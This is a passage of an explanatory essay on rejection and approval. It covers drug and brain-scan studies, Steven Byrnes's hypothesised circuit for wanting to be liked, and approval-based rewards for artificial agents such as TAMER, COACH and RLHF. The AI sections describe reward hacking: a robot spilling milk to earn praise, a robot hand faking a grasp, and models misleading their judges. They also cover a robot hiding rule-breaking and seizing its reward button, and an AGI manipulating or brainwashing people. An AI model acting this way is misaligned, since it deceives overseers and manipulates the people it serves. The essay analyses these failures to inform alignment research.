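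If the drug weakens all emotions, an effect on hurt feelings would be evidence that rejection is emotional, which nobody doubts, but not that it is a kind of pain. But the evidence that the drug weakens all emotions is also uncertain. Garrison and colleagues analysed brain-wave responses to emotional pictures in 143 people, more than in either of Durso's studies, and found no effect of the drug. They also found no effect on responses to feedback in a learning task. The drug may change people's ratings without changing these brain waves, or its effect on ratings may be less reliable than it first appeared.

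A better experiment would measure the same people's reactions to rejection, acceptance, physical pain and something unpleasant but painless, such as a disgusting smell. A drug that acts on a mechanism shared by rejection and physical pain should weaken those two reactions most. One that dulls emotion in general should weaken all four, including the pleasure of being accepted.

### Opioids and connection

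Opioids give a more specific test than acetaminophen because researchers know which receptors they act on. Scientific American describes research from the 1970s in which opiates reduced both pain and rodents' small distress squeaks. This fits the idea of a shared system. However, a drowsy animal may also squeak less, and an opiate might comfort an isolated animal by imitating the effect of company.

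In 2013 David Hsu and colleagues injected 18 people with a radioactive tracer that attaches to opioid receptors. When the brain releases its own opioids, they compete with the tracer for these receptors, so less of the tracer attaches. Rejection by potential dates appeared to release opioids in several regions, including the ventral striatum and the amygdala. Hsu's team thinks this release soothes the distress of rejection, much as it relieves pain. But acceptance also appeared to release opioids in some areas, so their release is not a sign of pain alone.

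In a 2016 experiment, Tristen Inagaki and colleagues gave 31 people naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, for four days and a placebo for another four, in random order. Participants felt less connected to others while taking naltrexone, both in daily reports and during a laboratory task. This is stronger causal evidence than the tracer study because the researchers changed the receptors' activity. However, the experiment concerned the warmth of existing relationships and does not show that blocking opioids makes rejection hurt more.

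The opioid experiments are therefore reasonable evidence that a system involved in pain relief also contributes to feeling close to people. The evidence that acetaminophen relieves hurt feelings is much weaker. It rests mainly on the small difference in DeWall's daily reports, and later studies found an effect only in some people or on other measures. If the difference in DeWall's study is real and as large as reported, a new trial would need about 170 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it, nearly three times as many as DeWall's team tested.

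## A proposed brain circuit for wanting to be liked

If approval is a reward, the brain must have some way to recognise it, but none of the experiments with scanners, animals or drugs shows how. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, proposes a detailed answer in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). He describes a circuit that makes people want their friends to be happy, and argues that the same circuit makes them want to be liked.

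This is a hypothesis, and nobody has identified most of the neurons it requires. Byrnes calls the first steps "rock-solid" and feels "pretty good" about the middle ones, but says his circuits for particular social instincts are speculative and "oversimplified at best". He has revised the account several times, most recently in a preprint dated May 2026.

### Concepts without labels

Byrnes thinks the cortex learns everything it knows by finding patterns in sensory input, and then patterns among those patterns. The resulting concepts have no labels. In his example, the cortex might store that pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823, without anything marking the first as a person and the second as a smile.

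*Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), an earlier post by Byrnes, explains why this is a problem for any innate wish to be liked. Suppose your acquaintance Rita makes a remark about politics that implies she thinks you are stupid. You understand the insult using learned concepts of Rita, politics and grammar. The genome can't connect an innate reaction to the neurons that represent the insult, because it can't specify in advance which neurons those will be. Learning can't simply make the connection either, because it needs a signal that indicates when it is right, and the brain would have to get that signal from somewhere.

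Byrnes calls this a symbol-grounding problem because innate circuits have to react to the meaning of concepts they cannot interpret. The problem is this severe only if the cortex learns from scratch, and Byrnes admits that someone could reject that assumption because of the difficulty. If evolution built a few concepts of other people into the cortex, innate reactions could connect to those.

### From a smile to a signal

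Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* compares it to an artificial neural network that starts with random settings and adjusts them through training. The genome specifies the steering subsystem, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem and produces rewards and other innate signals.

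The steering subsystem contains simple detectors. One might respond to the way a spider moves, so it would also respond to some harmless centipedes and miss a motionless spider. Byrnes proposes similar detectors for people, which respond to faces, voices, ways of walking and soft touch. They all trigger what he calls the social attention reflex, a quick, involuntary shift of attention towards the person. Shultz, Klin and Jones report in *Neonatal Transitions in Social Behavior and Their Implications for Autism* that newborns turn towards caregivers in a reflex-like way, and that more flexible social behaviour replaces these reflexes within about six months. This is good evidence for innate detectors of people, but it doesn't show that they do the other things his proposal requires.

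People also react to a spider they have only heard about. To explain this, Byrnes adds "short-term predictors", groups of neurons that learn which concepts tend to come just before an innate reaction. They use the standard learning rule, so after a few encounters the concept of a spider is enough to make the predictor fire, which can set off the reaction. In the same way, the thought of a friend can trigger the social attention reflex when nobody else is in the room.

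One kind of predictor learns about a person's own feelings. It receives concepts that describe the state of the body, such as "pleasure", and learns which of them go with the steering subsystem's actual pleasure signal. Byrnes's key idea is that this predictor learns from a person's own feelings and then, for an instant, responds to somebody else's:

1. You learn from your own experience that pleasure goes with smiling.
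2. While you are paying attention to your own body, the predictor learns that the concept of pleasure goes with real pleasure.
3. Zoe appears, and the social attention reflex briefly disconnects your concepts of feelings from your own body.
4. Zoe's smile activates the concept of pleasure, and the predictor fires.
5. A gate that opens only during the reflex passes the signal on. The steering subsystem can therefore treat it as Zoe's pleasure rather than yours.

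The fourth step works because "I am happy" and "she is happy" share a concept, just as "I am juggling" and "she is juggling" do.

The learning rate has to fall to zero during the reflex so that the predictor doesn't unlearn its response. Suppose it outputs 0.6 when Zoe smiles, but you feel no pleasure yourself. With a learning rate of 0.2, the output would fall to 0.48 after one smile and to about 0.06 after ten. With a learning rate of zero, it would stay at 0.6.

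All this takes a fraction of a second and needn't involve imagining Zoe's point of view. It works only for feelings, because the steering subsystem has innate signals for pleasure, pain and arousal. It has no innate signal for saxophones, so it can't use the fact that Zoe is looking at one.

### Friends, rivals and bosses

Knowing that someone is pleased doesn't by itself make a person care, so Byrnes adds a signal that ranges from positive for a friend to negative for an enemy. When it is positive, the other person's pleasure is rewarding and their displeasure is unpleasant, which produces compassion. When it is negative, both effects reverse, which produces spite and delight in a rival's misfortune.

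A third signal tracks how important the other person is. Byrnes feels warmly towards both his boss and his neighbour but reacts more strongly to his boss's feelings. He attributes the difference to arousal, a brief jump in alertness when someone important appears. This response may be partly innate, such as a reaction to tall people, who could win a fight. It is also partly learned, because a boss can change an employee's life.

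A simple way to combine the three signals is to multiply them:

reward = arousal × friendship × the other person's apparent pleasure

Byrnes doesn't give an equation, so this formula and the numbers below are only an illustration. Friendship and pleasure can be negative.

| Person | Arousal | Friendship | Apparent pleasure | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boss | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| Neighbour | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.144 |
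| Rival | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.6 | −0.27 |

The neighbour is the better friend, but the boss's pleasure is nearly twice as rewarding as the neighbour's. The rival's pleasure produces a negative reward of the same size as the boss's positive one. If the rival were displeased by the same amount instead, the reward would be +0.27.

Byrnes used to think people want to be liked by those they admire. He now thinks the stakes matter more than admiration. His nine-year-old son badly wanted to impress his parents but hardly cared about a four-year-old who idolised him. That example fits both views, since a nine-year-old is unlikely to admire a four-year-old. A better reason for the change is that a boss's praise can matter a great deal to someone who respects the boss only mildly.

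The friendship signal is the vaguest part of the account. Byrnes suggests that people who bring good things come to count as friends, but he attributes most of the calculation to other instincts he has not yet worked out.

### Why eye contact matters

As described so far, the circuit makes people want their friends to feel good. Byrnes argues that it needs no additional part to make people want their friends to feel good about *them*, although this seems to require one that detects what the friend is thinking about.

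An earlier version of his post uses eye contact to argue that Zoe's feelings affect you most when her attention is on you. When she looks you in the eye, your social attention reflex fires strongly and she is almost certainly thinking about you, whereas if you hear her voice in the distance, she may not know you are there. Your reflex also fires strongly, with her attention on you, when she turns to face you in sunglasses or walks up and says "hey".

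Suppose Zoe's pleasure rewards you 100 times, and 90 of those times she is talking to you or looking at you. Your thought just before the reward was usually "Zoe is pleased with me", so you learn to find that thought attractive. In this way, an innate reward for Zoe's pleasure leads you to want her approval.

A reader asked how an innate circuit could tell that Zoe was trying to get someone's attention. Byrnes replied that it doesn't have to. People's brains react to loud, close or high-pitched sounds anyway, and Zoe has learned to use these reactions. If a quiet "hey" fails, she says it louder, waves or pokes the person.

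But the circuit can't detect why Zoe is pleased. She may smile at you while thinking about her lunch. The argument holds only if people's feelings during eye contact are about the person in front of them often enough for the pattern to be detectable. This seems plausible for conversation, but nobody has measured it.

On this account, the two motives can also differ in strength between people. Someone who hardly notices people in the distance, but reacts strongly when addressed, would get most of their rewards while others were attending to them, and so would grow up with a strong wish to be liked and less compassion. Byrnes suggests the opposite for many autistic people, who may find eye contact so intense that they avoid it. He also predicts that extraverts and thrill-seekers, if their arousal is generally low, will care more about status relative to compassion. He says he has not checked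 this and that it is not a strong prediction.

### From approval to pride

People can enjoy approval long after it happens, or before it happens. *Social drives 1* (2025), another of Byrnes's posts, gives the example of an important person who says something confusing. An hour later you realise it was a compliment and feel the reward then, although only your thoughts have changed.

Byrnes explains this with the spider example. If only the sight of a spider were unpleasant, an animal could end the discomfort by closing its eyes, and it would still be in danger. It is safer if the belief that a spider is nearby is unpleasant too. Evolution couldn't build a detector for that belief, but the predictors can extend the innate reaction from seeing a spider to thinking about one. They can extend the reaction to Zoe's pleased face in the same way, so that imagining her approval produces a weaker version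 of the reward.

Pride could develop from there. A student who has often pleased a teacher with careful work starts to picture the teacher's reaction while working alone. Each time, the thought of being careful comes just before a small reward, until being a careful person feels good in itself. In his 2022 post, Byrnes offers his own experience as evidence. When a friend is impressed by something he did, he feels proudest at the exact moment he imagines the friend's reaction. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, a 2026 post, he points out that people can even care how they would look to someone who doesn't exist, such as a cartoon character.

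If imagining approval is rewarding, Byrnes's proposal needs an explanation for why people don't spend all day doing it. A reader raised a similar objection about imagining that others are happy. Byrnes replied that people can't freely choose what to believe. Someone who knows that Sally is miserable can't believe she is happy, just as someone at a desk in Boston can't believe they are diving off Madagascar. But he declined to explain why *wishing* that Sally were happy isn't rewarding, because he doesn't want to discuss those details of brain algorithms in public, so nobody else can check that part of the argument.

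### How well it fits the experiments

The circuit fits some of the evidence on praise. In Swann's experiments, people who had to choose quickly between two evaluators picked the favourable one, whatever they thought of themselves. A circuit that registers only how pleased an evaluator seems would produce this choice, because it doesn't compare the evaluation with the person's view of themselves. The circuit also fits the finding that people who deny caring about others' opinions still react to those opinions, since the reflex is involuntary.

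For the same reason, the circuit doesn't explain why people with low self-esteem sometimes choose the critic when they have time to think, or why they are less committed to a spouse who thinks highly of them. The formula has no term for a person's self-view. Byrnes could add another motive, such as a wish for accuracy or a fear of disappointing an admirer, but then that motive would explain the findings, not the circuit.

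Strangers' approval is also difficult for the circuit to explain. If a stranger is neither friend nor enemy, the friendship value is zero and so is the reward. But in Will and colleagues' experiments, likes from strangers raised people's self-esteem. The circuit can explain this only if people treat strangers as slightly friendly from the start.

The formula fits exclusion worst. The players who leave someone out in Cyberball show no displeasure, and the actors in the original waiting-room version carried on happily. The formula predicts that watching friendly people enjoy themselves should be mildly pleasant, even for the person they are ignoring. It predicts the opposite for a despised group, so exclusion by cheerful Klan sympathisers should hurt much more than exclusion by cheerful allies. The small experiment that tested this found no such difference.

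Warning people that they would probably be excluded hardly reduced their distress, so disappointed expectations of attention probably don't explain it. Exclusion may well act on a different drive. Byrnes thinks loneliness has its own circuit, and cites the hypothalamic cells that control the need for company in mice. But if exclusion acts on that circuit, studies of exclusion, the best-studied form of rejection, are little help in understanding his proposed circuit for wanting to be liked.

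He does not discuss the finding that people feel excluded even by players they know are computer programs. Crude detectors could help explain it, since they would react to anything enough like a person, whatever the participant believed. *Social drives 1* describes similar false alarms, such as concern for the welfare of teddy bears. But the figures in Cyberball have no voices and barely any faces, and the robots that made people feel excluded looked like a lamp and a ball. So the feeling would have to come mostly from learned predictors, and it is unclear what feeling they would attribute to a lamp.

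### Readers' objections

One reader of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* suggested that people might have innate responses to facial expressions, which would make the borrowed predictor unnecessary. Byrnes answered that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. He added that people quickly become aware of anything that sets off an innate reaction, but usually don't notice very brief expressions.

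The second point doesn't apply to ordinary smiles, which are easy to notice. Innate responses to smiles and warm voices would also work as an explanation for blind people, and they would fit the finding that five-month-old babies prefer approving tones. Byrnes accepts a similar explanation for why rats help other rats, which is that a happy squeak might simply be rewarding to hear. Such innate responses could give learning a starting point in people too, and they require much less machinery than a gate and a reflex that redirects attention.

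A reader of *Social drives 1* listed emotions that seem to contradict its account, such as envy of a friend who wins an award, when the friend's pleasure should be rewarding. Byrnes replied that envy may not be a social emotion, because seeing Sally with a juice box reminds you of the juice you can't have, just as an empty shelf in a shop does.

The same reader pointed out that people can admire a rival. Byrnes thinks they switch between seeing the rival as a friend and as an enemy, perhaps within a second or two, but never see the rival as both at once. As for guilt over something nobody will discover, he thinks people can still feel some fear of being caught even when they are sure they won't be.

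Each reply is reasonable, but together they make the theory hard to test. If friendship can reverse within a second, almost any reaction to a rival fits the theory. The reader complained that Byrnes seemed to be "adding more gears" to the model with each answer. Byrnes said he knew the risk of inventing explanations after the fact and that much of his reply was early brainstorming.

### Could approval be a learned reward?

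The main alternative is that approval is a purely learned reward, which children come to value because pleased adults bring food and comfort.

In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes gives several reasons for thinking that the wish to be liked is innate. It would have helped our ancestors, since people help those they admire. Children want admiration from a very early age, even when it brings them no obvious benefit. Adults want it even from people who can't help them. Byrnes says he would be more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thinks highly of him than that an obscure official does, even if the official could do more for him. He believes the desire exists in all cultures but varies greatly between people and is nearly absent in some psychopaths. He argues that learned habits vary less. For example, almost everyone scratches an itch with their fingernails.

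These reasons are weaker than they look, because learning could explain the same observations. Children in every culture depend on adults, so they all have the chance to learn that approval brings rewards. By the time children show off, they have seen thousands of pleased faces followed by something nice. A learned taste for the approval of important people could extend to film stars. Learned tastes can also vary a great deal, as people's hobbies do.

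A better argument against a purely learned taste for praise is that it should fade once praise stops predicting reward. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes says that a desire soon fades when the thing desired no longer predicts reward. But useless praise is mixed in with useful praise throughout life, so a learned taste for it might never fade.

Another reader proposed a middle position, in which innate reactions first teach a baby simple concepts, such as eyes and voices, and later reactions build on those concepts during set periods of development. On this view, the brain never has to find the concept of being insulted in a fully developed adult cortex.

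Byrnes's own theory also combines innate and learned parts. It proposes that people find it innately rewarding when another person seems pleased, and that the wish for approval develops from this through experience. The theory's main attraction is that it doesn't require evolution to have built a detector for approval, which takes too many forms for one to work. Evidence of learning doesn't count against the theory, as long as the learning starts from an innate response to other people's feelings.

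### Finding the neurons

Human brain scans have little to say about the central parts of the circuit, because the hypothalamus is small, deep and hard to see with fMRI. Byrnes suggests where to look for each part, with varying confidence:

| Part | Suggested location |
|---|---|
| Detectors of people | Superior colliculus for sight and inferior colliculus for sound, both in the brainstem |
| Social attention reflex | Probably the hypothalamus, but he is guessing |
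| Most short-term predictors | Amygdala, lateral septum or nucleus accumbens |
| Predictor of one's own feelings | Perhaps the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex; he says he doesn't know |
| Friend-or-enemy signal | Probably two groups of cells in the hypothalamus that inhibit each other |
| Arousal | Locus coeruleus, a group of about 30,000 neurons in the brainstem |

The locus coeruleus is a brain structure known to play a role in arousal, but nobody has found the cells for the reflex or the friend-or-enemy signal.

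Byrnes himself doubts that psychology experiments could settle the matter. Suppose researchers compared people's stage fright with how much they looked at the audience's eyes. If frightened people looked more, he could say that eye contact causes the fear, and if they looked less, he could say that they were avoiding eye contact. Because his theory can explain both results, neither would support it.

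Byrnes proposes starting with the neurons instead. Researchers would find the cells that detect faces, trace where they send their signals, and study each destination as a candidate for the social attention reflex. Failing to find a single group of cells would not refute the theory, since Byrnes allows that the brain could do the same calculation in several ways.

Two further experiments could provide stronger evidence against the theory. According to the theory, when someone looks at a person, the areas that represent feelings briefly stop following that person's own body. Researchers could test this in patients who already have electrodes implanted for medical reasons. If those areas kept following the patient's own body, the theory would be wrong about how the brain separates Zoe's pleasure from one's own. For the other experiment, researchers would first have to find the reflex cells,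 and then silence them in young monkeys. If the monkeys grew up indifferent to their companions' distress but as eager as other monkeys for friendly attention, the two motives could not come from the same circuit.

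## Building an approval reward into an artificial agent

Engineers can give an artificial agent a reward for approval without knowing how the brain computes one. But they have to settle details that psychologists can leave vague, and each choice changes what the agent learns to do.

Engineers need to decide what counts as approval. A program could detect the word "great", but this is a poor sign of approval, since people often say it out of politeness and an agent could play a recording of it. A smile is harder to fake, but the person may be smiling about something else. The program could also estimate how pleased the person feels about what the agent did. This is closest to what engineers want, but some estimates will be wrong, and an agent that learns from reward will tend to find actions for which the estimate is too high.

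The reward can depend on the level of a person's approval or on changes in that level, as self-esteem seems to. It can also satiate, as the need for company does in mice. An agent that had received enough praise for the day would have no reason to seek more, although it might start pestering people once the need returned.

Engineers also have to choose whose approval the agent is rewarded for. A household robot rewarded for anyone's approval could be manipulated by a burglar who compliments it, while one rewarded only for its owner's approval would have no incentive to consider what guests think. Copying human reactions wouldn't settle the choice, since people feel rejected even by a robot that looks like a lamp.

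### The robot that spills the milk

Suppose a household robot gets 1 point whenever its owner says "great". After it cleans the kitchen and gets its point, it can earn more only by spilling some milk and wiping it up. If the owner never sees the spills, the robot can earn ten points by doing this ten times, while a robot that keeps the floor clean earns one.

In a positive reward cycle, an agent returns to where it started and gains net reward on the way. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed the problem in 1999. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) describes a pigeon that gets food for each step towards a button. Stepping away from the button becomes valuable too, because the pigeon can then step forward and eat again. A trainer can punish the backward steps, but in a complicated task the trainer would have to foresee and block every such loop.

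One solution is to reward changes in a level. For example, the level could be how clean the owner would rate the kitchen, from 0 to 10, if they saw it.

| Event | Level | Reward for praise | Reward for change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot cleans the kitchen | 4 to 10 | 1 | 6 |
| Robot spills milk unseen | 10 to 4 | 0 | −6 |
| Robot cleans it up | 4 to 10 | 1 | 6 |

The spill and the second cleaning together earn 1 point under the first scheme and nothing under the second. The same is true of any loop, however long, because the levels in between cancel out:

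total reward = (L₁ − L₀) + (L₂ − L₁) + … + (Lₙ − Lₙ₋₁) = Lₙ − L₀

Here L₀ is the level at the start and Lₙ the level at the end. A loop ends at the level where it began, so the total is zero.

The prediction errors in the self-esteem model cancel in much the same way. Each error changes the expectation by the error times the learning rate, so the errors add up to the total change in the expectation divided by the learning rate. In the earlier example of three likes and a dislike, the errors add up to 0.476 and the expectation rises by a fifth of that, about 0.095. An agent rewarded by these errors would gain nothing overall from losing people's approval and winning it back.

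However, rewarding changes in the level works only if the level falls when the robot does harm. Suppose the level is the owner's opinion of the robot. If the robot spills something unseen, the owner's opinion doesn't fall, and it rises when the owner sees the robot hard at work cleaning it up. The robot can gain reward from this trick until the owner's opinion can rise no further. Rewarding changes therefore limits how much reward an agent can get by deception, but some incentive to deceive remains.

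### Praise as a comment

Engineers can also change how the agent interprets praise. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) studied what people mean by praise when they train someone. They asked 39 people to train virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. The dogs had to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden. Each of 24 dogs took a single step, and people responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

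A dog could follow the path for three steps and then return to the start through the garden. The average feedback for this six-step loop added up to +1.20, so a dog maximizing its reward would have repeated the loop and never entered the house. Thirty-six of the 39 people gave feedback that gave at least one loop a positive total. They should have been able to see the problem, since 35 said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing. Many even praised dogs that stayed on the path but walked away from the house.

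*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) first reported an experiment in which 37 people trained a single dog that improved over several days. They gradually gave it less praise, but the loop still yielded a reward of +0.67 on the last day. In a longer version, the dog performed perfectly for seven days. By then the loop yielded only about 0.19, which was not significantly different from zero, though people still praised the correct steps.

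In the strongest test, from Ho and colleagues' 2019 paper, 180 people each trained a virtual dog controlled by one of six learning programs. Four of the programs were built to collect as much reward as possible, and the other two treated feedback as evidence of what the trainer wanted. All six learned to stay on the path, but only those two reliably learned to go into the house. The other four kept turning back to collect more praise, and their trainers didn't reduce the praise that made this worthwhile. All six programs did learn the task from simulated trainers, which gave a large reward only for reaching the house and punished steps into the garden or back along the path.

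Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards and punishments to communicate. Their experiments show clearly that people's feedback suits a learner that treats it as information. The experiments are weaker evidence of what people intend, because a trainer could fail to spot the loop or not know how to close it. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) provide more direct evidence about intentions in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, which found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates disapproval.

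Treating praise as information would also explain why its effects can last. In an example from *Social is special*, a mentor praises a student for writing short, clear sentences, and the student keeps writing them after the mentor stops reading the work. If praise were only a reward, the student should stop, just as an animal abandons a path that no longer leads to honey.

But a learner that treats praise as information still needs a reason to act on it. In the dog experiments, the programmers supplied one by making the program choose the action it inferred the trainer wanted. A child might act on praise because parents usually know what will turn out well, or because pleasing them is rewarding in itself. So an artificial agent may still need an approval reward even if praise carries information, but the finding suggests that the reward should come from doing what people approve of rather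 than from each word of praise.

### TAMER and COACH

Engineers had already built agents that treat praise as feedback on a particular action. In 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER, which learns to predict how a trainer will judge each action in each situation. It chooses the action with the best predicted judgement, regardless of what might follow. A TAMER robot would therefore have no reason to spill milk in order to be praised for cleaning it up.

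TAMER assumes that a trainer's judgement of an action doesn't depend on how well the agent usually behaves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption with another virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Participants watched it behave badly, passably or well for two rounds. In the third round every dog behaved passably, and participants rated its first step from −50 to 50. The average rating was +9.8 for dogs that had been bad, −18.3 for those that had been passable and −10.8 for those that had been good. On average, then, participants praised the step when it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour and criticised it when it didn't.

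MacGlashan and colleagues designed a method called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) to learn from this kind of feedback. It treats feedback as an estimate of an action's advantage:

advantage = value of the action − average value of what the agent currently does

COACH, an algorithm that learns from human feedback, makes an action more likely after praise, less likely after criticism, and changes nothing when the trainer is silent. The feedback should reflect the action's advantage, which is its value minus the average value of the agent's current choices. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 5 and 10. If the agent nearly always chooses the worst, the middle action has an advantage of about +4, and the trainer should praise it. Once the agent nearly always chooses the best, the middle action has an advantage of about −5, and the trainer should criticize it. The best action's advantage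 is then almost zero, so the trainer can stop praising it.

Real trainers only roughly follow this formula. The dogs that were passable throughout had not changed, so their advantage was about zero, yet people criticised them more than any others. Ho's trainers also kept praising dogs that had been perfect for a week. People seem to respond partly to improvement and partly to whether an action is right.

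MacGlashan and colleagues also compared COACH with TAMER on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. COACH learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but not the two that combined skills, and it tended to forget earlier training. Suppose that, after a burst of praise, TAMER predicts 5 points for staying still and 3 for moving forward. If the trainer then gives 1 point for staying still, the first prediction falls towards 1. Once it drops below 3, the robot moves forward, even though the trainer has just praised it for staying still. With COACH, any praise for staying still makes the robot more likely to do so again. This is a real weakness in TAMER, but the comparison was informal, and the only trainer was one of COACH's developers.

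COACH can reinforce mistakes made before the action being praised. People take between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds to react, so the method also gives some credit to earlier actions. In the robot test, this credit halved about every half-second for ordinary praise. For strong praise it took nearly four minutes to halve, which helped the robot learn long sequences. But if the robot spilled milk and then wiped it up, strong praise for the wiping would also reinforce the spilling.

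Later versions of both methods used neural networks and more complex inputs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) adapted COACH to learn from raw images of the game Minecraft and compared it with a similar version of TAMER.

Human approval has since become a standard part of training large language models. Developers typically ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a second model to predict these preferences, and use its predictions as the reward. The language model learns to maximise predicted approval, so it can be rewarded for misleading the people who judge it. In an early example that OpenAI described in 2017, a simulated robot hand learned to move between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

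Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, developed a related idea in the 2010s. His "approval-directed" agents would do only what their supervisors would want, so they wouldn't lie to a supervisor who wanted the truth. Steven Byrnes, who proposed the brain circuit for wanting to be liked, discusses the idea in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) and warns that it "sounds much simpler than it is".

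### A reward that responds to thoughts

Byrnes doubts that rewarding an agent's visible behaviour can produce anything like human pride. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, a 2025 essay, he imagines secretly pressing a reward button whenever a robot follows a rule. He expects the robot to learn to want people to see it following rules, and to deceive them when that works better. If the robot could see the button, it would eventually try to take control of it.

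People often follow rules when nobody is watching, which Byrnes attributes to the reward from imagining a friend's approval. This reward would also help people carry out long plans. Someone saving for a car won't have it for months but can feel proud today, perhaps while telling a friend about the plan.

Byrnes calls the reward for real or imagined approval "Approval Reward", and the reward for a friend's happiness "Sympathy Reward". He expects powerful agents trained by reinforcement learning to lack Approval Reward unless programmers deliberately add it, and he says "we don't even know how to do that". He accepts that language models behave somewhat as if they had it, because they learn by imitating people, but takes no position on whether this will last as the models become more powerful.

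### Three ingredients

Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers how to add such rewards to brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that learns by algorithms similar to the human brain's. He assumes that somebody has already built one, that it is indifferent to human welfare and that attempts to stop such projects have failed. The programmers can still choose its reward function. He lists three things they would need:

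| Ingredient | Options | Byrnes's view |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts of human feelings that the reward function can recognise | Give the AGI similar feelings and copy the brain's method; let it watch people, then find and label the concepts it has learned; write the concepts by hand | Leans towards finding and labelling them; doubts that writing them by hand makes sense |
| Using those concepts when it notices or thinks about people | Detect faces and voices, draw the AGI's attention to the person, and perhaps reward that attention | Sees no other plausible plan |
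| Rewards triggered by those thoughts | Videos of people for Sympathy Reward; live conversation for Approval Reward | Sees no other plausible plan |

Approval Reward requires conversation because people in a video aren't reacting to the AGI. Someone could give the AGI a problem and say "great!" when it found the answer. The reward would depend on how the person felt about the AGI, and the word "great" is only a clue to that feeling. Programmers could also use face recognition to choose whose approval mattered. Byrnes notes that parents can't make this choice for their teenagers.

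If programmers label the AGI's concepts and keep correcting the labels from new examples, the AGI may eventually reach situations where the examples no longer capture what the programmers meant. If they stop correcting the labels, the labels may come to mean something else as the AGI's understanding keeps changing. Byrnes has no solution to this and thinks people face a version of the same problem.

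### Pride in what?

An AGI with these rewards might take pride in honesty or merely in seeming honest. Byrnes describes two ways people come to be proud of something, using the example of Bob, who becomes a wine expert. In the "person-first" route, Bob's friends and heroes admire wine experts, so he becomes one. In the "desire-first" route, Bob starts out loving wine, comes to admire others who share his enthusiasm, and then feels proud of being someone they would admire.

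Byrnes prefers the second route for an AGI. If programmers make it want the approval of someone called Hugh, he will sometimes approve because the AGI was honest and sometimes because it said what he wanted to hear. These occasions have only Hugh's approval in common, so the AGI is likely to learn to win it by whatever means work. Byrnes also thinks seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, because how the AGI comes across is what predicts Hugh's immediate reaction.

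He would instead give the AGI an innate dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. It might then admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and take pride in doing so itself. He would still want it to seek some approval from real people, partly because it should share its insights with them.

The argument against relying on Hugh is strong. The experiments with virtual dogs support part of it, since programs that treated praise as a reward in itself learned to collect it and never finished the task. The case for the alternative is much weaker. It rests largely on how Byrnes explains his own scrupulous honesty, and he admits he may favour the idea because it is familiar. He is also unsure how a private taste turns into social pride. Many people love solving puzzles without being especially honest, so delight in understanding may not be enough.

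### What could go wrong

Byrnes worries that the AGI will care about the wrong beings. It might be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or waste resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Programmers could tune its detectors to respond to people rather than animals, and rely on people's own concern for animals to protect them. But accurate detectors wouldn't fully solve the problem. Sympathy for someone who is suffering feels bad, so people sometimes shut that person out, and an AGI with Sympathy Reward could learn to do the same.

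An AGI that wants admiration might also manipulate its admirers. Byrnes imagines it brainwashing people into becoming fans, then altering their brains so they could adore it even more. Large differences in power make this worse, because a superintelligent AGI could devise lies that nobody would ever uncover, avoiding the risk of exposure and shame that cheaters face among equals.

Byrnes's main counterargument is that approval also produces motives that don't depend on getting a reaction. For example, people can care what a cartoon character would think of them, even though they can't brainwash the character. He also worries about being caught even in lies that wouldn't bother anyone, yet he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them in public. He concludes that his honesty comes mostly from pride, not from fear of how others will react.

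But pride may need occasional real approval to last. Byrnes concedes that people often go astray when they are isolated or have unchecked power. He hopes programmers could remove this weakness from an AGI, but suspects that the labelling dilemma causes it. One reader of his 2025 essay reported replacing their imagined judge with a fictional character of their choosing, and soon feeling proud of selfish acts that had never made them proud before. This is only one person's account, but an AGI able to modify itself might find such a change much easier. Byrnes told another reader that he has "strong concerns" about whether Approval Reward would work in an AGI. He currently thinks pride can survive great differences in power, but only if the AGI develops it in the right way.

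Sympathy Reward poses a further danger because an AGI that cared only about how people feel might keep everyone permanently drugged. Pride in respecting people's wishes should restrain it, but the AGI might gradually shift society's norms until people accepted the drugs. Byrnes answers that an AGI with foresight would notice this drift and object to it. He also argues that there must be some strength at which Sympathy Reward matters without overwhelming everything else, though he doesn't know what it is.

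Byrnes's favourite proposal is a truth-seeking AGI that studies the dangers of more advanced AI and tells people what it finds, but he expects even this to fail. He offers no finished plan, which would need a list of its assumptions and a way to test each one. His next step is to return to humans and study how differences in innate drives lead some people to seek the truth and others to say whatever will please.
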